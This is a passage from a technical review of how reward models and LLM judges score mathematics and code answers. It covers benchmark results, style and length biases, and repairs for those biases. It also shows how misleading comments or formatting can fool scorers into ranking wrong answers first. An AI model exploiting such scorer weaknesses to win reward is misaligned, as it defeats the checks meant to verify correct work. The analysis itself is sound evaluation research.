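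*RewardBench 2* uses new prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, so reward models are unlikely to have been trained on them. Its mathematics section runs from school geometry and physics to university calculus and chemistry. Each prompt comes with one correct answer and three incorrect ones. The responses in the benchmark as a whole come from 20 models. Majority voting produced candidate labels for the mathematics samples, and the team then checked every sample by hand. The table shows how often each scorer ranked the correct answer first.

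| Scorer | Type | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 89.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LLM judge | 85.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 74.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | reward model | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | reward model | 69.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | reward model | 62.8% |
| Random choice | none | 25.0% |

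Skywork-Reward-V2 is the second generation of the Skywork reward models, and its 8-billion-parameter Llama version led the benchmark overall. In mathematics it put the correct answer first on 142 of the 183 prompts, compared with 115 for the first-generation model of the same size, so failures fell by 40%, from 68 to 41. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on about 19. The team tried two prompts for each LLM judge and reported the better result, which helped the judges a little. With only 183 prompts, gaps of a few points between neighbouring rows could be noise, but the improvement between Skywork generations is too large to be noise alone.

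These best-of-four percentages are not directly comparable with the pairwise ones from PPE, but they put bounds on pairwise accuracy. The correct answer outscores all three wrong answers when it ranks first and at most two otherwise. A best-of-four score of s therefore implies a pairwise accuracy between s and s + ⅔(1 − s). For the first-generation Skywork model, that range is 63% to 88%, which includes its 70% on MATH in PPE. For the second generation, it is 78% to 93%, so the newer model has probably improved on pairs too, though it still makes errors that a good LLM judge avoids.

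There is much less evidence for code, because *RewardBench 2* has no code section. Later papers often report PPE results as a single average over the five test sets, so readers can learn little from them about code. For example, in September 2026 *Diffusion Reward Models* listed InternLM2-7B at 60.4% for correctness, an average that combines a fairly good MATH score with a code score below chance. Two other older reward models in the same comparison, Eurus-RM-7B and Starling-RM-34B, averaged almost the same, at 60.0% and 60.3%.

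All three also did modestly on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, scoring between 58.4% and 63.8%. Each score again combines subjects, so it doesn't show how they did on code or mathematics alone.

### Judges that can solve the problem but misjudge the answers

Small LLM judges tested in 2025 still scored lower on PPE than the best 2024 reward model, Athene-RM-70B. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested eight judges with 7 billion parameters from the Qwen 2.5 family. Their average correctness scores ranged from 56.7% for an ordinary chat model to 65.5% for the team's own judge. Athene-RM-70B had reached 69%, though it is ten times as large.

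The researchers also asked the judges to solve the same problems, and those that solved more generally judged more accurately. When the prompt included the correct answer, accuracy rose to around 95% for all the judges. The main obstacle to accurate judging was therefore working out the right answer.

Yet the judges misjudged between 14.9% and 35.2% of the problems they could solve, depending on the model. On MATH, the basic Qwen 2.5 model picked the wrong response for a third of the problems it had solved itself, while a version trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 did so for 15.3%. Some of these failures may come from random variation, since a model that solves a problem once may not solve it again while judging. Sun and colleagues found that the judges were worse at solving problems when asked to evaluate someone else's answer.

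### What the newer scorers learned from

Some newer reward models still learn from general preference data. One version of the scorer in *Diffusion Reward Models* uses 273,000 preference pairs from Tülu 3, and the other uses 569,000 responses rated for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. The *RewardBench 2* team trained its own reward models on preference pairs from Tülu 3 and Skywork. Its best model based on Llama 3.1 70B, shown in the table, scored 69.9% in mathematics, about the same as the first-generation Skywork model with 27 billion parameters.

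The underlying language model also mattered in these experiments. Reward models based on Qwen 2.5 7B did better in mathematics than those based on Llama models with 70 billion parameters, while the team found no clear trend for the preference data. Qwen's chat models are also strong at mathematics. Apparently, much of a reward model's ability to judge mathematics can come from the language model it is based on, with the preference labels adding little. If so, its score is weak evidence that people's preferences indicate which answers are correct.

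Better data or a different training method probably explains the improvement in Skywork-Reward-V2, since both generations compared above start from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark result doesn't show whether the newer data are cleaner chat preferences or include more labels based on correct answers, so we can't yet attribute the 77.6% to chat preferences alone.

The judge from Sun and colleagues, which scored 65.5% on PPE, was trained partly on correctness. Its 20,000 training pairs include human choices from HelpSteer3, mathematics problems, and knowledge questions with checkable answers. For the knowledge questions, the team sampled several responses from two Qwen models and used an automatic checker to find a correct and an incorrect one. During training, the judge first solves the problem itself. On problems with an answer key, it receives half of its reward for a correct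 solution and the other half for choosing the correct response.

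## Why style can outweigh correctness in the score

InternLM2-7B scored below chance on MBPP-Plus because something other than correctness raised the scores of incorrect programs. A reward model can learn this bias from its labels if annotators miss an error and choose the better-looking answer. It can also learn the bias when the labels are perfect, because a network learns to recognise style more easily than correctness.

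### What annotators' mistakes do to the score

Consider pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, where one of the two is also more polished. An annotator spots the error with probability q and then picks the correct answer. An annotator who misses the error picks the more polished answer with probability s. If the incorrect answer is the polished one, the correct answer wins with probability

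q + (1 − q)(1 − s)

If the correct answer is the polished one, it wins with probability

q + (1 − q)s

Suppose an answer's score rises by a points if it is correct and by b points if it is polished. The correct answer leads by a + b if it is the polished one and by a − b if it is the plain one. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when, in each case, the sigmoid of the lead equals the share of labels that favor the correct answer.

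For q = 0.3 and s = 0.7, the correct answer wins 79% of the time when polished and 51% when plain. This gives a + b = log(0.79/0.21) = 1.32 and a − b = log(0.51/0.49) = 0.04, so a = 0.68 and b = 0.64. The table repeats the calculation for other values of q, with s still at 0.7.

| Errors spotted (q) | Correct answer wins if polished | Correct answer wins if plain | Correctness weight (a) | Style weight (b) |
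|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 65% | 1.18 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 79% | 51% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 10% | 73% | 37% | 0.23 | 0.76 |

In the last row, the polished incorrect answer always outscores the plain correct one. Yet if polish is equally common among correct and incorrect answers, annotators preferred the correct answer in 55% of pairs overall. If their mistakes were random, that majority would be enough for a reward model to learn the right order. But the mistakes favor polish, so the plain correct answer wins only 37% of the time against the polished incorrect one, and more labels would only make that estimate more precise.

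The ranking reverses when q, the share of errors that annotators spot, falls below 1 − 1/(2s), where s is the strength of their preference for polish. This threshold is 17% for s = 0.6, 29% for s = 0.7 and 44% for s = 0.9. If annotators spot at least half of the errors, no preference for polish is strong enough to reverse the ranking.

Values of s somewhat above one half are plausible. *Patterning in Practice* cites earlier measurements in which people or models chose the longer response in 56–63% of pairs in open preference datasets. These figures are a rough guide to s because they include pairs where the annotator spotted an error, and they cover only length.

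Real datasets also contain pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong. In these pairs, the polished answer wins 70% of the time. If they make up half of the data and q is 0.3, the best fit is about a = 0.71 and b = 0.75. Style then outweighs correctness, even though annotators spot errors as often as before. Filling a dataset with problems that are too easy or too hard for the model answering them can therefore strengthen a style bias.

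The calculation assumes that the effects of correctness and polish add up, that the network can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and that annotators spot errors equally often in polished and plain answers. The last assumption is doubtful. Polish may hide errors, as it seemed to in the Stack Overflow study, but clear comments could also make some bugs easier to find.

### When the network cannot see the error

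Suppose instead that the labels are perfect but the network can't detect errors, so a is zero. If the polished answer is the correct one in 80% of the training pairs, the loss is lowest at b = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, so the network learns to reward polish even though no annotator did.

Style can outweigh correctness through what researchers call shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy feature that predicts the label in its training data instead of the harder feature that determines it. Headings and length are easy to detect, but to tell whether a program needs `<` or `<=`, the network has to work out what the program does. Polish and correctness can easily go together in training data, for example when a stronger model wrote most of the preferred answers.

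Ranking then exaggerates the preference. If annotators choose the polished answer 60% of the time, the fitted style weight is 0.41. But a reward model with that weight ranks the polished answer first whenever the two answers would otherwise score the same. This may partly explain why, in the same earlier measurements, reward models turn a mild imbalance in the labels into a strong correlation between length and score.

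The two causes predict different results when both answers have the same style:

| What drives the score | Correct answer more polished | Same style | Incorrect answer more polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network sees errors, but the labels favour style | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| The network sees only style | 100% | 50% | 0% |

These are extreme cases, and a real reward model can combine both. Same-style accuracy is still the best guide to whether the model detects errors at all.

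### Testing three styles of the same answer

*RM-Bench* compares the effects of style and correctness by using correct and incorrect answers in three styles. For each code or mathematics prompt, it sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. These were usually detailed and formatted with Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. GPT-4o then removed the formatting to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that version to make a concise one.

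One task is to write a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so "14.5" should give 15. The incorrect answer uses Python's built-in `round`, which returns 14 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. The detailed version of this answer, unlike the concise one, falsely claims that `round` "rounds away from zero for halfway cases" and so meets the requirement. A reader who doesn't know the function may find this reassuring.

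Three correct and three incorrect versions make nine comparisons, which form a 3×3 matrix. The benchmark averages them in three groups:

- Easy: the correct answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted than the incorrect one.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the incorrect answer is more detailed or more heavily formatted.

The team tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The most widely quoted result is for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons. It had the best overall average, although several other models did better on the hard comparisons. The 46.6% is an average across chat, code, mathematics and safety. The model's hard accuracy was about 93% on safety, but 30.7% on code and 28.4% on mathematics.

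| Reward model | Maths: hard | Maths: normal | Maths: easy | Code: hard | Code: normal | Code: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 28.4% | 65.9% | 87.6% | 30.7% | 56.9% | 75.9% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 48.3% | 64.2% | 73.1% | 27.0% | 53.7% | 78.8% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 43.0% | 60.2% | 76.2% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 69.0% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 67.4% | 68.2% | 64.9% | 37.1% | 56.6% | 76.3% |
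| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 67.0% | 71.6% | 75.5% | 22.8% | 50.0% | 76.3% |

In mathematics, all five models detected some errors when the styles matched. The Skywork model ranked about two thirds of those pairs correctly, but it usually scored the incorrect answer higher when that answer looked better. The two InternLM2 models had similar same-style accuracy and kept most of it in the hard comparisons, so a model can detect some errors without having a strong style bias.

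In code, same-style accuracy was between 50% and 61%. With 228 items, chance can shift a result by two or three points, so only Nemotron was clearly better than guessing. A style preference in the labels can't fully explain these low results, because it would leave same-style accuracy high. The models mostly failed to find the bugs, and the more detailed answer then usually got the higher score.

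The calculation used for the labels also gives a rough estimate of how strongly correctness and style affect the rankings. In each domain, half the sum of the log-odds of the easy and hard accuracies measures the effect of correctness, and half their difference measures the effect of style. For the Skywork model, this gives 0.51 for correctness and 1.44 for style in mathematics, and 0.17 and 0.98 in code. The correctness figures imply same-style accuracies of 63% and 54%, both about three points below the measured ones, so treating the two effects as additive fits the data reasonably well. For InternLM2-7B, the estimates show a larger effect for correctness than for style in mathematics (0.92 and 0.21), but the reverse in code (close to zero and 1.19).

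OffsetBias, the most accurate reward model on MBPP-Plus, reached only 53.7% on the RM-Bench code pairs with matched styles and strongly favoured the more detailed code answers. Its success on MBPP-Plus may depend on how those programs were written, since the RM-Bench results rule out both a general ability to find bugs and a general dislike of long answers.

Some of the hard comparisons may unfairly disadvantage the correct answer, since a summary can drop steps that help a reader check it. This concern is greater in mathematics, where the concise correct answers average 319 tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process) and the formatted ones 720. In code, the averages are 503 and 664. Within each style, correct and incorrect answers have nearly the same average length, so length alone does little to reveal which answer is correct in the same-style comparisons.

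Because Nemotron rates correctness and verbosity separately, it can be used to test whether a separate correctness score solves the problem. In mathematics and code, its correctness ratings for correct and incorrect answers overlapped heavily. The two sets of ratings separated clearly only in safety, where one answer refuses a harmful request and the other complies.

### The same model trained on different preferences

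The results also include four reward models with 13 billion parameters from the Tülu 2.5 series. Each was trained on 60,000 pairs from a different preference dataset, so comparing them shows how much the choice of chat preference data matters.

| Preference data | Maths: hard | Maths: normal | Maths: easy | Code: hard | Code: normal | Code: easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 13.9% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 15.5% | 50.6% | 83.9% |
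| StackExchange | 15.9% | 51.2% | 85.8% | 21.8% | 53.7% | 80.3% |
| HH-RLHF | 36.0% | 56.3% | 70.6% | 43.9% | 50.7% | 57.9% |
| Nectar | 63.6% | 47.8% | 32.1% | 55.4% | 49.1% | 44.0% |

Hard accuracy in mathematics ranged from 14% to 64%, while same-style accuracy stayed between 48% and 56%. The choice of training data changed the strength and even the direction of the style preference, but made little difference to error detection. Of the four models, the one trained on Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot answers, had the best hard accuracy and the worst same-style accuracy. It did well on the hard comparisons because it preferred plainer answers, which are always the correct ones in those comparisons.

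Hard accuracy alone is therefore misleading. The four models are also built on the same fairly weak base model from 2023, and a stronger one might learn more about errors from the same preference data.

Length and Markdown are only two of the possible style cues. *RM-Bench* found that another Tülu 2.5 model strongly preferred code-only answers to answers that also explained the code. The benchmark's three styles don't isolate this preference, so its results can miss or misrepresent it.

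### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for long answers, sometimes too aggressively. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-V2 family, one from the *RewardBench 2* team, and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

For their length test, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to solve each GSM8K problem 100 times and took one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then padded the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, while the incorrect ones averaged 184. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution first with the original correct one and then with the padded one.

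All five models showed a statistically significant length bias. The DeBERTa model performed at chance on the original solutions but usually picked the correct one once it was padded, because the model favoured long text. Several newer models had the opposite bias and often ranked a short incorrect solution above a padded correct one. A reward model used to check mathematics shouldn't choose a wrong answer because it is shorter, even though users may well prefer the shorter solution when both are correct.

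Confident wording also affected scores. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers about mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. All five models preferred a direct incorrect answer to a hedged incorrect one. Hedging only the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6% across the models.

The researchers also found that reward models raise or lower a score depending on how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. When developers compare answers from different policies, this bias can give an incorrect answer an advantage because its phrasing is familiar. *RewardBench 2* had already found that reward models tend to rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher.

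A bias in one subject doesn't predict the bias in another. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the Skywork-V2 model based on Qwen3 1.7B. Its original hard accuracy on RM-Bench was 55.3% in code and 49.0% in mathematics, well above that of the first-generation Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. *Patterning in Practice* reports that the second generation learned from 26 million curated pairs, over 300 times as many as the first. Yet the new model agreed with the human choice in only 22.9% of 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much Markdown. None of these pairs were about code.

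### Removing style from a finished reward model

Some repairs change how the score uses the network's internal state and leave the rest of the network alone. The final linear layer computes the score as w·h + c, where h is the internal state, w is the layer's list of weights, and c is a constant. If a direction p in the space of internal states (scaled to length 1) corresponds to length, the repair is:

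new w = w − (w·p)p

Moving the internal state along p then no longer changes the score. Fein and colleagues find the direction by subtracting the average internal state for short correct answers from the average for padded ones. They remove that direction from h instead of w, which has the same effect on the score when the final layer is linear. On GSM8K, the repair narrowed the gap between short and padded correct answers without reducing accuracy on the short ones. A similar repair reduced the bias against uncertainty, but such a simple correction did not work for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) or model-style bias.

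BiasReducer has directions for seven attributes, including length, formatting and confidence, which Liu and colleagues identify from measured differences between responses and deliberate rewrites. For each attribute, they choose how much to remove, allowing accuracy on held-out preference pairs to fall by at most two percentage points. On a new dataset, the method combines up to four corrections without using the preference labels. The table shows hard accuracy on RM-Bench before and after the combined corrections.

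| Reward model | Code: before | Code: after | Maths: before | Maths: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 55.3% | 62.3% | 49.0% | 56.2% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 25.6% | 36.1% | 25.7% | 28.6% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 24.0% | 28.3% | 31.6% | 42.6% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 24.9% | 38.0% | 66.8% | 65.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 32.3% | 53.8% | 31.4% | 46.8% |
| Mean | 32.4% | 43.7% | 40.9% | 48.0% |

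The mean gains were 11.3 points in code and 7.1 in mathematics. Fine-tuning the same reward models on extra pairs designed to weaken style cues produced mean gains of 3.3 points in code and 5.2 in mathematics. InternLM2-7B had little style bias to remove in mathematics, which probably explains why it improved only in code.

Even so, the repaired models averaged in both subjects slightly below the 50% that random guessing would score on these comparisons.

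The gains also don't show that the models became better at finding errors. If two answers have the same style, the difference d between their internal states has almost no component along the style direction p, unless p also carries information about something else, such as correctness. The repair changes the score gap between the answers by −(w·p)(p·d), which is close to zero when p·d is. Liu and colleagues report only hard accuracy on RM-Bench, which would also rise if the repair overcorrected and made the model prefer plain answers.

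Same-style accuracy limits how much removing style bias alone can help, because a model with no style preference would score about the same in all three groups. For the first-generation Skywork model, same-style accuracy is about 66% in mathematics and 57% in code. Removing the bias completely could more than double its hard accuracy in mathematics, but its code rankings would remain close to guessing. InternLM2-7B would reach only 50% in code.

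### Retraining on different data

Changing the training data could in principle help more. When style already predicts the label, a network can fit that pair without learning anything harder. Giving such pairs less weight might make it learn to detect errors instead.

*Patterning in Practice* tests this approach on a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on the Skywork preference data. The method estimates each training pair's "susceptibility", meaning how giving the pair more weight would change the model's losses on the easy, normal and hard parts of RM-Bench. It then calculates new weights that should make the model do worse on the easy part and better on the hard part, and retrains the model with them. A finer version sets separate targets for each subject.

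The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over chat, code, mathematics and safety. It includes SteerRM, another 2026 method, which adjusts the internal features of an already trained reward model. The SteerRM figures come from a different reward model with 8 billion parameters.

| Repair | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted data, three targets | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
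| Reweighted data, fifteen targets | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| SteerRM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |

Hard accuracy rose by at least ten points each time, while same-style accuracy barely changed. With fifteen targets, overall accuracy also improved by 1.7 points. The log-odds calculation suggests that this came from weaker style bias alone, because the estimated effect of style fell from 1.13 to 0.71 while that of correctness stayed at about 0.8.

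The gains may also be partly specific to RM-Bench, since the method used that benchmark's answers to set the new weights. On RewardBench 2, which the method did not use to set them, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and 4.3 with fifteen. The weights transferred to smaller and larger Gemma 2 models, and partly to Llama 3.1 8B, so they reflect something about the data that isn't specific to one model.

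These results average over four subjects, so a loss in another subject could mask an improvement in code or mathematics. But reweighting can only emphasise information already in the dataset. If ArmoRM missed a bug when it labelled a Skywork pair, giving that pair more weight won't teach the new model to find it.

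## What changes the score when the problem or solution is altered

Length and formatting are properties of an answer alone, but correctness also depends on the problem. Researchers can therefore test whether a score follows correctness by changing the problem and rescoring the same answers. If the answer is identical, any change in its score must come from the prompt, as *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out. Researchers can also keep the problem fixed and edit the answers.

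The ranking of answers should change when an edit changes which answer is correct, but not when an edit, such as renaming a variable, makes no difference to correctness. A useful scorer has to meet both conditions, since one that gave every answer the same score would still meet the second.

Raw scores can mislead because a new prompt may shift them all together without changing the ranking, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise*. In an example from *Counterfactual Invariance*, a Skywork-V2 reward model scored identical responses under prompts that differed only in a person's race. Responses written for the prompt about a white person scored 0.331 points higher under that prompt than under the one about a black person. For responses written for the prompt about a black person, the difference was 0.153. Only the gap between these two shifts can change a ranking.

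### Removing the question from mathematics scorers

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), studied four reward models trained on mathematical correctness. None of them is a chat reward model. Two are process reward models from the Skywork-o1 series, which is separate from the Skywork chat reward models. The other two, an outcome and a process reward model, are based on Llama 3.1 8B.

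The researchers sampled several solutions to each problem, altered the scorer's input, and checked whether the highest-scoring solution was correct for the original problem. The table shows the average accuracy on four test sets (MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math) with eight samples per problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the solutions for the Skywork scorers, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model wrote those for the Llama scorers.

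| Scorer | No scorer | Intact input | Question removed | First half of steps cut | Second half of steps cut | Questions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1 process, 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.2% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Skywork-o1 process, 7B | 64.4% | 66.7% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 64.3% | 64.4% |
| Llama outcome, 8B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.6% | 24.0% |
| Llama process, 8B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 30.8% | 29.7% | 23.2% |

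Xu and colleagues conclude that removing the question has little effect, but the loss looks larger relative to the accuracy the scorer adds. The Llama outcome model raised accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, losing more than a quarter of its benefit. The Skywork scorers added at most 2.3 points even with intact input, and differences of less than a point between conditions could be chance.

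Shuffling pairs each solution with the question from another problem. This removed the entire benefit of the Llama scorers, but a perfect judge would lose its benefit too, because every solution is wrong for the new question and solving the old one no longer merits a higher score. The drop shows that these scorers use the question when they are given one.

Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in each question with random ones and measured how much the scores changed. In the plots for the smaller Skywork scorer, changed numbers affected the scores most, shuffled questions less, and removed questions least. The effect of changed numbers was strongest on GSM8K.

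A large change in score can be right, because the paper defines the ideal score as the probability that a solution is correct for the given question. If the numbers in the question change, a correct solution becomes wrong and its score should fall from, say, 0.9 to nearly zero, while an incorrect solution's score of 0.1 should hardly move. The plots combine both kinds of solution, so they don't show whether the right scores moved. Scores changed less when the questions were shuffled, which is harder to justify because a solution to an unrelated problem is just as wrong as one with outdated numbers. This scorer may partly be checking whether the numbers in the question and the solution match.

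The scorers also depended on the written steps. Deleting every step and leaving only the boxed final answer changed the scores most, even though a judge that had worked out the answer itself would still recognise it. When the Llama scorers saw only the first half of the steps, which normally doesn't include the final answer, they still picked correct solutions more often than the baseline, so they could find some signs of success or failure there.

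Changing individual steps also reveals weaknesses in process reward models. *EST-PRM* (2026) inserts redundant restatements or checks into solutions, or reorders steps where their logic allows it. These edits can change the scores even though the final answer stays the same, and the main weakness differs from model to model. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PRM-BiasBench, a 2025 benchmark that replaces correct steps with faulty ones, fluent but faulty steps can keep a high score.

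### Hiding the question from chat reward models

Gui and colleagues ran a similar test on reward models trained on preferences, as part of a study of how selection changes with the number of samples. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500. Two reward models scored each answer with the original question, with the placeholder "Question omitted", with a question from another problem, and with no other text in the conversation. The table shows pairwise accuracy, which the paper calls rank accuracy.

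| Reward model | Question shown | Question masked | Question shuffled | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 74.1% | 69.8% | 61.3% | 58.1% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 81.2% | 79.2% | 63.9% | 79.9% |

Masking the question lowered the Tulu model's accuracy by 4.3 points and the Skywork model's by 2.0. Replacing it with a wrong question lowered their accuracy by 12.8 and 17.3 points, respectively. The Skywork model was the more accurate of the two and had the larger drop with a wrong question. Its high accuracy with a masked question therefore doesn't mean that it scores answers regardless of the question.

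The answer-only version removes the question and also presents the answer as a message from the user instead of the assistant. The Tulu model dropped to 58.1% in this version but scored 69.8% when a placeholder preserved the normal conversation format. Most of the drop therefore came from the format, and researchers who only delete the question could wrongly attribute it to the missing content.

Both reward models still did better than guessing when the questions were shuffled, even though the question shown could not help them identify the answer to the original problem. Some wrong solutions are recognisable on their own, for example by an arithmetic slip. Others may be unfinished. The language model had to stop after 1,024 tokens, and solutions were graded by their boxed final answer, so one that was cut off would usually count as wrong. A reward model could rank it low without knowing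 the problem.

### Solutions that restate their problem

Xu and colleagues argue that the scores depend mainly on whether a solution is coherent and little on whether it solves the problem. The results could also arise because a written solution often restates its problem, in which case masking the question removes little information, while a wrong question adds a contradiction. For example, "From x² = 3x, dividing both sides by x gives x = 3" contains the whole equation, so a reader can find the missing solution x = 0 without seeing the question.

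The second reading explains why masking did so much less harm than shuffling. It also predicts that masking will do more harm when solutions leave out important details of the problem. Gui and colleagues' results on GSM8K offer some support, though they cover only the full question and the answer-only version. GSM8K problems are short stories with numbers, and a solution can begin "12 × 3 = 36" without repeating what the story asked for. When the question was removed, Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B lost 7.1 points on GSM8K but only 1.3 on MATH-500. Two smaller Skywork models lost 10 to 11 points on GSM8K and 3 to 4 on MATH-500. The change of chat role was the same on both test sets, so it can't easily explain the difference. The Tulu model lost about 16 points on both, which doesn't fit the pattern.

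A solution's restatement of the problem can't fully replace the original question, though. If the solution misreads the problem but solves the misread version flawlessly, only the original question reveals the mistake. High accuracy with masked questions could mean that such mistakes were rare in the test. A better experiment would separate misread problems from calculation errors and check whether the reward model catches both when it has the question.

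### Rewriting code and mathematics

Researchers can test whether a model's ranking of answers is stable by editing the answers without changing their correctness. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of edit to the pairs in RewardBench. They tested seven reward models and three LLM judges that were among the highest-ranked open models on RewardBench in December 2024. The edits included paraphrases and typing errors, but not for code and mathematics, where a small change of wording can change the meaning.

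For Python, they used four edits:

- shortening both programs by renaming variables and removing unnecessary spaces
- adding the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs
- adding "# bad" to the correct program and "# good" to the incorrect one
- appending the incorrect program to the correct one, and the correct program to the incorrect one

The appended code never runs, because every original program ends with a `return` statement. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, all correct solutions put the final answer in a box, while all incorrect ones put it under an "# Answer" heading, so a reward model could rank every pair correctly from the box alone. The researchers swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged.

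| Scorer | Code: original | Code: shortened | Code: "bad" on both | Code: misleading comments | Code: other program appended | Maths: original | Maths: formats swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93% | 91% | 93% | 22% | 15% | 95% | 73% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 85% | 89% | 15% | 13% | 98% | 91% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 96% | 94% | 94% | 56% | 39% | 94% | 95% |
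| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 80% | 62% | 60% | 39% | 49% | 91% | 71% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B (LLM judge) | 98% | 96% | 94% | 63% | 81% | 84% | 79% |

Six of the seven reward models lost no more than eight points on shortened code, so their rankings did not depend much on descriptive variable names. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model lost 18 points.

Misleading comments lowered accuracy much more, to between 10% and 56% across the seven reward models, so most of them usually scored the faulty program labelled "good" above the correct one. The edit is extreme, and a user might reasonably dislike a program with "bad" on every line, but the comments don't change what the program returns.

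The appended programs are a cleaner test of code understanding, because both responses contain the same two programs in opposite orders. Only the program before the `return` affects the result. No reward model exceeded 50%, and URM reached only 13%. One explanation is that the final lines influence the score too much, since the wrong response now ends with the correct program. The 70-billion-parameter judge did much better, at 81%, though its score also fell, by 17 points.

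In mathematics, swapping the formats did not affect InternLM2-20B, which fits its weak style bias on RM-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model lost 22 points, so part of its high RewardBench score came from the box around the answer, in addition to any advantage from human-written solutions.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response y with a human rating s and a paraphrase y′, the loss is:

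[r(x, y) − s]² + α[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]²

The second term penalises any difference between the two scores, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The training data were open-ended conversations with no dedicated code or mathematics. Even so, the model trained with the penalty ranked 69.1% of the edited code and mathematics pairs correctly, compared with 65.9% for a conventionally trained model. Its accuracy on the original pairs was lower, at 84.9% compared with 86.6%, and it still did 15.8 points worse on the edited pairs than on the originals. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same benchmark to test other training methods on Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5.

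### Which edits should move the two counting functions

The counting functions from the start show what a complete test would need. The terse function includes both limits, as the user asked, but the commented one leaves out the upper limit.

| Edit | Correct function afterwards | What the ranking should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rename `count` to `total` | terse | stay the same |
| Delete the docstring and comments | terse | stay the same |
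| Add "# good" to every line of the commented function | terse | stay the same |
| Add a line after `return count` | terse | stay the same |
| Change `n < hi` to `n <= hi` | both | the commented function should gain on the terse one |
| Ask for a count that excludes the upper limit | commented | reverse |
| Ask for a function that sorts a list | neither | put a working sorting function above both |

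The last edit needs a third response because the new prompt alone could lower the scores of both counting functions.

If the request is hidden, a reward model could still detect the error in the commented function, because the code contradicts its docstring, which describes the count as "inclusive". It can check a solution that restates its equation in the same way. Once the docstring and comments are removed, the two functions are correct answers to different requests, and nothing in the code shows which one the user wanted.

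Changing the request to exclude the upper limit is therefore the most informative edit. With the comments removed, the correct result for [1, 5, 10] is now 2, so the function that failed before passes and the terse one fails. If a reward model's scores don't depend on the request, it ranks the two functions in the same order both times, whatever features of the code raise its scores. It gets exactly one of the two rankings right, which gives 50% accuracy, but it never gets both right, while random guessing would do so 25% of the time. The number changes by Xu and colleagues come closest to this test, but they replaced the numbers at random and measured how much the scores changed, without checking whether a newly correct answer ranked first.

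## Picking the best of many mathematical answers

Developers can run a language model many times on the same mathematics problem and choose one of its answers. They can do this without a reward model by majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. A chat reward model is worth using only if it is more accurate than majority voting or makes the vote more accurate.

### Three selection rules

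Majority voting uses only the counts, and best-of-N uses only the highest score. Reward-weighted voting uses both. Suppose the policy writes N solutions y1, ..., yN to a problem x, and solution yi ends in the final answer zi. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total:

total(z) = sum of r(x, yi) over all i with zi = z

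If every solution had a score of 1, the total would equal the count, and weighted voting would be the same as majority voting.

An LLM judge can also supply the scores. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that tests judges as evaluators for methods that use extra computation when answering.

### Two problems with 40% correct solutions

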